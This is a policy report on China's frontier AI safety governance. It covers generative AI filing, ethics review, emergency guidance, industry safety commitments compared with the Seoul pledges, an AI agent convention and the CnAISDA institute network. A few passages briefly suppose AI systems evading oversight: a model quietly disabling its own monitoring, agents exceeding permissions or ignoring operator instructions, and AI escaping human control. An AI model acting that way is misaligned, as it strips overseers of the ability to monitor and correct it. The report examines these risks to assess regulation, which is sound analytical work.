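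The measures do not mention open weights. Publishing a file for others to download is hard to describe as providing a service, and a 2025 article in *Science* by Chinese legal scholars and industry specialists treats open-source releases as exempt, according to Concordia AI. A developer that also runs a public chatbot has to file for the chatbot, but the text does not make it wait for a filing number before it uploads the weights. (China's new export controls are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

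TC260-003 put some indirect pressure on open releases. It directed providers that built services on another company's foundation model to choose one that had completed filing, which gave developers a commercial reason to file. The 2025 standard has no such clause, but the easier registration route still requires a filed model, so some of that incentive remains.

The *Science* paper expresses some unease about the exemption, citing "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggesting more caution with frontier models. The concession is notable because one co-author, Wu Shaoqing, works at DeepSeek, whose business relies on open releases. However, the paper does not call for open weights to go through filing.

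### Ethics review before development

The ethics review measures, which MIIT and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026, apply earlier in development. Concordia AI reports that universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that condition. A later section covers DeepSeek's own committee and its policy on systemic risk.

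An organisation can send a review to an outside service centre instead. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and a centre that did the first cannot also do the second. This rule, which was added to the draft, is sensible because it stops a centre from checking its own work.

How much the committees will examine dangerous capabilities depends partly on supporting documents. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute have announced plans for standards on ethics risk assessment, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. CAICT has also signalled that it may set up a review centre. Institutes under MIIT, which led work on the regulation, would then write the detailed criteria and might also carry out reviews for developers.

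Concordia AI's summary describes these duties but lists no penalty for a company that skips a review. Skipped reviews may be harder to detect than to punish, because training runs take place on a company's own computers, whereas anyone can find an unfiled chatbot in an app store. The reviewers may also work for the company whose project they are judging. Reviewers could probably insist on changes to a small university study, but they would need a good deal of independence to delay a flagship model that their company's management wants to release.

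Binding rules for particular products have developed faster. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies finalised a regulation on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. The agencies limited the regulation to services that offer continuous emotional interaction and dropped a requirement for a person to take over the conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts. Providers must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and alert a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies also banned virtual partners for minors. Concordia AI had expected the agencies to drop duties that were hard to carry out at scale. The final version suggests that industry's practical objections had more influence on general duties than on child protection.

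### Emergencies, liability and the Cybersecurity Law

China revised its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 and added an article on AI. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in a chapter on support and promotion and gives developers no new duties, according to Concordia AI. But the 2023 measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law, along with several other laws, for penalties.

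TC260's guidance on AI emergencies, issued a month before the revision, gives companies more practical detail. It covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks on AI systems. Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society.

| Level | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
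| 2 | Major | A mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | None given in Concordia AI's account |
| 4 | General | None given in Concordia AI's account |

Under the guidance, the company should prepare a response team, run drills, and monitor the model's inputs and outputs. In an emergency, it might suspend the service or retrain the model. It should also notify regulators of significant incidents. The guidance's examples of harmful content include a model that shares hacking techniques, which is about the closest it comes to covering frontier misuse. A model that quietly disabled its own monitoring would not fit easily into any of the three types, unless the company treated it as tampering. Because the document is a TC260 practice guide, it has no penalties of its own.

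Under the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion, providers of AI software may also have to pay damages if they are at fault. Yablonskaya notes that the standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot. Lawsuits follow injuries, so they do little about frontier risks such as a dangerous capability that nobody has yet used. If someone did use a chatbot to attack a hospital's network, the provider might cite its successful filing as evidence of care. A court should give that evidence very little weight, because the filing test covers political and discriminatory content rather than hacking.

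### The enforcement record

The number of filings has grown quickly. The totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered on filed models |
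|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC cleared 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The 133 services it added in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one AI companion. Its list had only 748 entries in December 2025, so the far higher totals in some reports, such as 3,739 tools by April 2025, cannot refer to the same list.

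Refusals are much harder to count because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can adjust its model and try again. Some companies may do this repeatedly for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had completed filing. That figure is poor evidence that the process is strict, because academic institutes had developed 60 of the models and may never have wanted to launch them.

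The *Science* article, whose authors included specialists from DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as legal scholars, called for more transparency and more structured feedback, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025). CoinCentral also says that rejected applicants often receive minimal explanation, but it is unclear whether the authors or the reporter drew that conclusion. The complaint fits what the lawyers told Bit Wise about poorly formalised procedures that kept changing.

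These critics included Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law. Both are listed among the main drafters of GB/T 45654. Helping to write the standard evidently did not give developers all the information they wanted about how officials apply it. The article also called for developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems.

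Fines are difficult to total because Article 21 of the 2023 measures sets no amounts and refers regulators to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes. A fine for a chatbot may therefore appear in official records as a data or cybersecurity case. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The CAC's filing notice does not give the number of fines or suspensions.

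On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a private company that runs a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解石坡 and 赵攀, 2023), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, quotes the company telling developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China, including one from MIIT. Regulators can thus keep many products off the market without acting against each one, as long as app stores check for permits.

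These apps were removed because they lacked permits, and the filing reviews that lawyers described concentrated on content. A frontier risk was not the deciding factor in either case. Refusals stay private, so an official could have held back a model because it helped with cyberattacks, and the public might never have heard about it. But a secret decision would not show developers where the limit lies or give outsiders evidence that China enforces one.

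### Plans for an AI law

At the end of 2026 China still had no national AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, the NDRC, promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also spoke of safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. Three days later the national legislature's standing committee approved several laws, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among them. The committee did ratify the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

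Legal scholars have been more willing to propose a law. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote a model law of around 30 pages. Nanjing University scholars published a 13-page alternative in April 2026, and Caixin reported on a Zhejiang University draft in October. The Nanjing draft would ban some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and impose duties on high-risk activities, including those involving systems whose capacity for automated decisions or "social mobilization" could trigger systemic risk. It leaves most details to later regulations, so developers could not use it to determine which capabilities to test.

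Opinion on a comprehensive law remains divided. Two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed one out of concern that a rigid statute would not keep up with the technology. That concern has some merit, because the CAC has repeatedly changed its filing practice without new legislation, and a detailed statute would have made that harder. But there is a limit to what ministries can do by adapting rules written for public services.

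In an essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, Zhou Hui, who led the Academy of Social Sciences draft, argued that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an extreme risk. The 2023 measures let regulators suspend a public service, but Zhou's "safety valve" could also stop work on a model the public had never used. It would have strict conditions to prevent abuse, and Zhou expected it to come after the first comprehensive law rather than as part of it.

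## The industry alliance's AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published AI Safety Commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect their data and systems, and tell the public about their models' limits. CAICT, the MIIT institute that runs the alliance's secretariat, drafted the text, according to its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026).

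AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) provides the English text and lists the signatories. They include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and a ByteDance subsidiary, as well as younger model developers such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned, also signed. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, did not sign. By January 2026 the number of signatories had risen to 22, but CAICT's report does not name the new ones.

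There is little public evidence of how CAICT persuaded the companies to sign. One incentive may have been influence over later rules. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) points out that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020. Chinese regulators later built on this work in their rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this might have preferred to join the group from the start. Signing also placed little burden on companies, since the commitments had no timeline, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) noted.

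### What would count as a breach

The table gives the main promises under each commitment and an example of evidence that a company had broken it.

| Commitment | Main promises | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | A safety team and a designated leader, "realistic" risk baselines, "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases | The company has no team, no leader or no baseline |
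| 2. Model testing | Red-teaming before a model's release or update | The company released a model that nobody had red-teamed |
| 3. Data security | Encryption, access controls, action against poisoned training data | A leak exposes unencrypted user data |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Regular penetration tests and an incident response plan | After a break-in, investigators find that the company had no plan |
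| 5. Transparency | Public information about safety measures and about a model's capabilities, limits and risks | A model's documents leave out its limits or risks |
| 6. Frontier research | Research on risks from applications such as agents and robots, with published findings | The company publishes no such research for years |

Outsiders can easily check only the fifth and sixth commitments, because the evidence for those should be public. Even so, a company could argue that one sentence warning of occasional mistakes meets its commitment to describe risks. Most of the evidence for the other four is inside the company. A journalist might find out whether a developer has a safety team, but would probably need a leak to learn whether it had tested a minor update.

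Companies also have a lot of freedom under the first commitment, because each defines its own baseline. A developer that publishes its model's weights could call a usage licence an "appropriate" measure, although a licence cannot physically stop anyone from retraining the model.

The second commitment is clearer about when to test a model than about what to do afterwards. It involves red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find ways of making it misbehave. A company that finds a serious flaw this way and launches the model anyway has still kept its promise to test. The commitment prioritizes a large model's reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks.

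These are the priorities of a business customer who wants a dependable product. China Media Project interprets "safety" in the pledge as mainly political and calls the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and foreign views. But the pledge doesn't mention political content either.

### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces its text.

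| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts, before a release or update |
| Public information | Capabilities, limits and suitable uses, and how the company carries out its commitments | Capabilities, limits, suitable uses, risks and safety measures |
| Information for governments | More detail for trusted bodies, including the home government | No separate promise |
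| Thresholds | Levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable | "Realistic" risk baselines |
| Withholding a model | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No promise |
| Safety framework | Publication by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025 | No promise |
| Model weights | Protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | General security for data and infrastructure |
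| Open-source releases | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |

Singer found a strong resemblance between the two texts, including some identical language, and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones. Most of the resemblance is to one paragraph of the Seoul text, which comes before the numbered commitments and lists best practices such as red-teaming, cybersecurity, reporting a model's limits and researching its risks to society. The AIIA text has a close equivalent for each of these. It has little in common with the numbered commitments, which deal mainly with thresholds and what a company will do on reaching them, although both texts call for risk management throughout a model's life and for clear responsibilities within the company.

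The difference would matter most just before a launch. Suppose testers find that a new model gives an untrained person usable help in making a dangerous virus. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer should already have decided how much help is intolerable, and it must not release the model if safeguards can't keep the help below that level. The AIIA commitments call for the developer to follow its own risk procedures and tell the public about potential risks, but it could then launch the model without clearly breaking a promise.

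CAICT's researchers were familiar with thresholds by January 2026. In their report, they advise companies to decide how much frontier risk to accept, and cite OpenAI's framework as an example. But in summarising the Seoul commitments, they describe a promise to complete specified tests before release and leave out the promise to withhold a model. Singer suggests that the AIIA text has no red lines because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines might have looked too restrictive.

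The Seoul thresholds also have weaknesses. Each company sets its own thresholds and may revise its approach if it explains why. It can keep some details private for safety or commercial reasons, and the Seoul text sets no penalties.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The organisers had approached others, and Singer cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested. He sees a pattern of China launching a domestic version of an international idea so that the idea has Chinese roots. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. This pattern may explain why most companies signed a Chinese text first. But Singer's evidence is about how Chinese policymakers act, and he does not quote any company on why it did not sign.

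More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). CAICT's report counts 20 signatories by that September. In October, eight months after the deadline for publishing a framework, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

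### The July 2025 framework

CAICT presented a revised text, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, launched it with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the China Electronic Information Industry Development Institute and other bodies. The first five commitments are nearly the same as in the earlier version. In its announcement, CAICT highlighted two additions, on international cooperation and frontier risks.

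The seventh commitment is devoted to international cooperation. Companies would share their experience of assessing risks and support public education about AI. The addition on frontier risks is in the sixth commitment, under which companies would study how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". The framework defines neither phrase. It would be natural to read them as covering biological research and hacking, but a company could also apply them to something much less dangerous.

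The July version also drops a passage from the sixth commitment, a change that CAICT's announcement does not mention. In December 2024 the companies had promised to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as agents and robots. This was the closest the original came to addressing loss of control, and Concordia AI had singled out the sixth commitment as matching international priorities. The drafters may only have wanted to make room for the new sentence on misuse, but that sentence is a poor substitute, since an agent can ignore its operator's instructions without anyone misusing it.

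The framework has no list of company signatories. Its opening paragraph presents the members of CnAISDA, the network of institutes, as launching the commitments. Elmgren and colleagues called the framework a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent".

One reply to this criticism is that there was no second round, because the framework was the AIIA's plan for further work and companies had nothing to sign yet. DeepSeek and other large companies had also just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

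CAICT's publications partly support the reply. In July CAICT described plans to put the framework into practice with the "signatory companies" through disclosures and testing, and its later report counts signatures only for the 2024 text. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that the company had lost interest in the commitments. But the framework is written as a pledge. It uses "we", adopts the commitments as a "code of conduct" and sets out duties for teams "within the enterprise", which would be odd in a work plan.

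If no company signed the framework, no company has promised under either text to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk scenarios, which is a more serious consequence than the argument about DeepSeek suggests.

### What companies disclosed

In July 2025, 18 companies reported on how they were carrying out the original commitments. According to CAICT's report, the AIIA's disclosure website presents 43 "typical practices" on subjects including safety team structure, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The report's text does not name the 18 companies.

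The 43 practices average about 2.4 per company. If each company had reported one under each of the six commitments, there would have been 108. These figures are only a rough measure of detail, because one practice might cover several commitments and CAICT may have selected the 43 from a longer list.

Elsewhere in the report, CAICT gives examples of safety work at companies that signed the commitments, though it does not say whether these come from the disclosures:

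- China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI security risks, covering infrastructure and the provision and use of AI services.
- Alibaba has set compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.
- Tencent has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into it.

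These precautions are useful, but most are ordinary cybersecurity and legal compliance measures. The examples do not show how often red teams obtained dangerous answers or whether a bad result ever delayed a launch.

CAICT had not established a way to check the disclosures either. Its January 2026 report still described testing as something the industry could do "in future" to make sure companies' disclosures were true. CAICT already tests models for other purposes, as a later section explains, so it would have some experience to draw on.

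Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government. They concluded that companies should disclose how they meet public commitments, and do so in a form that others can verify. The AIIA's website partly meets the first recommendation. To meet the second, companies would have to publish more than descriptions of their procedures. For instance, a red-team report could include the questions asked, the model version and the share of attacks that succeeded, so that another laboratory could repeat the test.

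### The 2026 convention on AI agents

On 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, CAICT and 19 other organisations published a self-discipline convention on AI agents. The text of 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names CAICT and 17 of the others:

- **Internet companies:** Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Baidu and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video business
- **Device makers:** Huawei, Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi
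- **Cybersecurity companies:** Sangfor, QiAnXin and 360
- **Others:** Du Xiaoman, AsiaInfo, China Mobile Internet, Chang'an Communication and Shenyan Zhineng

DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, which all signed the 2024 commitments, are not among those named. Device makers are more prominent than before, which makes sense because an agent on a phone may be able to open other apps and spend the owner's money.

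The government had a direct part in this convention. Its May 2026 policy on agents called for stronger industry self-discipline, and the convention carries out that instruction. The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting. The companies made their promise after the government had asked for one, whereas in Singer's earlier examples an AIIA pledge came before regulation.

About half of the eight measures mainly concern growth. The founders want to connect agents from different companies, make them compatible, spread them through industry and share the technology widely. Under the measure on industry, they promise easy development tools and lower costs, according to 每日经济新闻's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共建智能体互联基础设施 加速智能体赋能千行百业* (2026).

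The security measure is more specific than anything about agents in the 2024 commitments. 科技日报's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports that it calls for risk assessment in advance, monitoring of running agents, and circuit breakers that trigger when an agent behaves abnormally. Companies should also share information about risks and deal with them jointly. The listed dangers include agents that exceed their permissions, leak private data or get out of control. This brings back loss of control, at least for agents, after the July 2025 framework omitted it.

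An agent sold without any circuit breaker would be fairly clear evidence of a breach. It would be harder to show that a circuit breaker was too weak, because the quoted passage does not specify which behaviour should trigger it. The commitment on components is even looser, since companies promise only to "make efforts" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources.

Some of the convention also covers technology not yet in general use. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told 科技日报 that connections between different companies' agents were still in technical trials. It may be easier to agree on safety rules now, before companies have built products that would be expensive to change.

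In July 2026, 31 companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, became the first to sign another pact on agents, this one covering personal information, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). Tencent and Baidu are thus party to this pact, the convention and the 2024 commitments. If one of their agents leaked a user's messages, all three texts would be relevant, and an outsider might struggle to tell which promise the company had broken.

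### A secretariat without sanctions

CAICT has been much better than the organisers of the Seoul summit at getting Chinese companies to take part, and it persuaded them to report back without setting a deadline. This is partly because CAICT asked for much less. Chinese developers also have more reason to respond to CAICT than to a foreign government, given the institute's role in standards and testing.

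Singer argues that MIIT's backing gives the commitments particular weight in China, but the CAC controls the filing procedure. The commitments would carry more weight if the CAC asked applicants for evidence of red-teaming, including tests of whether their models help users with weapons or cyberattacks.

CAICT also has a conflict of interest. It promotes the commitments, collects the companies' disclosures and plans to help test them, while its parent ministry wants the industry to grow. If CAICT found that a leading company had skipped its safety tests, saying so publicly would embarrass the company, the alliance and possibly the ministry. Warning the company privately would be much easier and might get the tests done sooner, but customers would not know that they had been using an untested model.

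The signatories agreed to "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the commitments include no penalties, no procedure for removing a company from the list, and no contact for complaints from customers or employees.

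## The China AI Safety and Development Association and its member institutes

CAICT presented the July 2025 commitments under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight Chinese universities and research institutes. The network mainly represents China in talks with AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that Britain, the United States and other countries created to study and test advanced models. It has no known powers over Chinese developers. Several of its members have more influence at home because they write standards, test models or advise officials.

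### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and invited China, despite criticism. Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes there. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper that draws on dozens of interviews, argues that these announcements encouraged a group of well-connected Chinese experts to seek their own institute. Several Chinese speakers publicly welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. A month later the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system, but did not specify which risks it should cover.

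Several groups then tried to become China's official AI safety institute. One started in Shanghai in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) followed in September. That same month, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". A website with the same Chinese name also appeared, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Yet weeks later, experts in Beijing still said that China had not announced its official institute.

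In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not one of the network's ten founding members, though some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. DigiChina could not establish why China was not a member. The organisers may have wanted to keep China out, or the Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow. Chinese officials might also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

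CnAISDA launched publicly on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the event and introduced the network as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. His institute's report, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), records more than 150 registrations at the venue.

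The founders presented six proposals for international cooperation. In the English text, they proposed that scientists and governments "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese text, they called for early warning about such systems but did not mention thresholds. The difference could matter in practice because a threshold fixes in advance which test result should trigger action, while a warning without one depends on someone deciding that there is cause for concern.

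The founders also wanted the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, promoted the network that week in a newspaper article that defended open-source models. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. Her argument works for faults that developers can repair, but it is much weaker for a model that can design a weapon, because nobody can recall the copies.

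### A research network without staff

The network's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" (网络, *wangluo*) describes the arrangement better than "association" does, because the members remain separate institutions and do the work themselves. The English name also reverses the Chinese order by putting safety before development. Singer and colleagues suspect that each order suits its audience, and that "association" may help avoid confusion with the international network of institutes. The organisers' own report on the Paris launch uses both orders in English.

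CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by an attendee of several side events there, called it "not even a concrete organization" because it had no secretariat or executive body. In October 2025 the three Carnegie authors reported in AI Frontiers that it still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The lack of a Chinese website suggests that it was not meant to supervise Chinese companies.

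The network's legal status is also unclear. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, China's planning agency, gave the first public confirmation of official backing in July 2025, when he said that the institutions had founded the network "with the support of the government" (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Huo's remark makes that more plausible, but he could have been speaking about a decision made outside the NDRC.

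The association and its members have government support, but no published rule gives them the right to demand a model, inspect a laboratory or delay a release. Members that test models need the developer's cooperation or a publicly available copy of the model. CAICT, for example, invites companies to register for its safety tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

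### What the members contribute

The eight founding institutions were still the named members in July 2026.

| Member | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Contact point, policy research, safety benchmarks and many of the best-known experts |
| Peking University | Academic expertise, including participants at the Paris launch |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Organised the Paris launch with Tsinghua |
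| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's research on AI ethics and safety |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Model testing, conferences and contacts with foreign scientists |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Large models of its own, and tools for testing other models |
| CAICT | Standards, tests for companies and the industry pledge |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and technical services for government |

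CCID is an unusual member of the association. Like CAICT, it belongs to MIIT, but it had played little part in international discussions of AI. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and some of its work concerns military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may be a member because it provides administrative support or because it represents the interests of industrial development alongside the safety researchers, and both explanations could be true.

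BAAI has some of the most useful foreign contacts. It has worked with Singapore on red-teaming. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes BAAI's close involvement in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest engineering. It trains its own large models, so its researchers know how to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks. Paul Triolo, writing for Asia Society after the 2026 World AI Conference, sees a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the testing tools while Beijing's institutes decide which risks to test for and why.

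The network's event at that conference suggests the division of work is less clear. A researcher from a Shanghai laboratory presented a model for grading the maturity of an organisation's safety work, which Triolo treats as a Tsinghua speciality, while Tsinghua's speakers covered safety benchmarks and automated testing. The institutes in the two cities may be competing for the same work as much as dividing it between them.

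Beijing-AISI serves the Beijing municipality and appears to test Chinese models for safety. It is not a member of CnAISDA, though its name makes it easy to mistake for the national body. The two are linked through Zeng Yi. He directs Beijing-AISI, and CnAISDA's website lists him among its leading figures, but the formal member is his academic institute. Tests by Beijing-AISI are therefore not CnAISDA tests, although Zeng may speak for both organizations.

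### How advice reaches officials

Four people show how closely academic and official posts overlap:

- **Xue Lan** advises the State Council as well as running his institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua.
- **Andrew Yao** is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He leads Tsinghua's AI college and helps convene the international dialogues. In 2026 he also chaired the World AI Conference's new academic meeting, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026).
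- **Fu Ying** leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds long-running talks on AI with American think tanks. She became the network's main public advocate, although its website did not mention her in June 2025.
- **Zeng Yi** sits on the national AI governance committee and has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of human extinction from AI.

The best-documented influence is on written rules and norms. Xue chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology's advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021, which called for keeping AI under human control at all times. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT, who both appear among CnAISDA's leaders, now help run TC260's AI safety working group. Wei also co-leads a standards programme at the World Internet Conference (2026). These posts let network members propose standards directly,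 but the network did not create the posts, which belong to the individuals.

Private advice is much harder to trace. In July 2025 Yao joined a meeting between Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns of AI escaping control, and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary. Chen is also a member of the Politburo, which consists of the party's top 24 officials. Concordia AI considers it likely that Hinton discussed AI escaping control, but the official summary does not identify the risks they talked about. Xi Jinping's 2024 public letter praising Yao's scientific work shows that Yao has high standing, but not that Xi took his advice on safety.

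In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took Xi's speech there as a sign that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership. But the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the network. Three months later Zheng said publicly that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. If he told the Politburo the same thing, an academic did warn China's leaders about losing control of AI, but the case for the network's influence is weaker.

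### Policy entrepreneurs and their sponsors

Singer and colleagues describe the experts behind CnAISDA as policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who promote an idea, build support for it and use political openings to get it adopted. In their account, Chinese scientists began worrying about extreme risks in the late 2010s. Foreign meetings then gave them allies and an example to cite. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics signed an international statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After the Bletchley summit, the experts could tell officials that other governments were creating safety institutes and that China needed someone to talk to them.

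The argument helps explain why the government backed the network, and it is also the source of the authors' main doubt. They think Beijing probably supported the network mostly to take part in global discussions. A scientist may want an institute because he fears advanced AI, while the official who approves it mainly wants China represented at the next summit. The network could serve both purposes for years before anyone had to choose between them.

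China Media Project is more doubtful that the experts can act freely, and argues that the party's political goals seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. University presidents in China are generally party officials, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that research priorities follow national objectives. Still, Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated" by AI. Political limits evidently allowed that warning, although warning about AI in general is safer than criticising a particular ministry for neglecting the risks.

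Observers also disagreed about why the government chose a network. Triolo calls it a deliberate model, similar to China's approach in semiconductors and biotechnology. In early 2025, Geopolitechs considered the lack of a single leader, or official indecision, a better explanation. The rival bids of 2024 favour the second view, at least for the origins of CnAISDA. A network let the government include most of the rivals without choosing a winner.

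### Tests at the World AI Conference

*Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how the themes of the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai since 2018, have followed the government's AI plans. The conference is convenient for safety announcements because it brings together senior officials, Chinese developers and foreign scientists. It also gives institutes a yearly deadline for finishing work they can present.

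Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference, where the organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for frontier risks. The action plan supported shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, but Concordia AI found no public indication of which government bodies would carry out the plan. The main change from the previous year was that safety was more prominent. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15, in a programme of more than 100.

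CnAISDA organised that stage, a three-hour plenary on development and safety. According to Concordia AI, it was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu could act on this risk because his institute designs tests and drafts standards, but the industry commitments that CAICT presented at the same session did not name these weapons.

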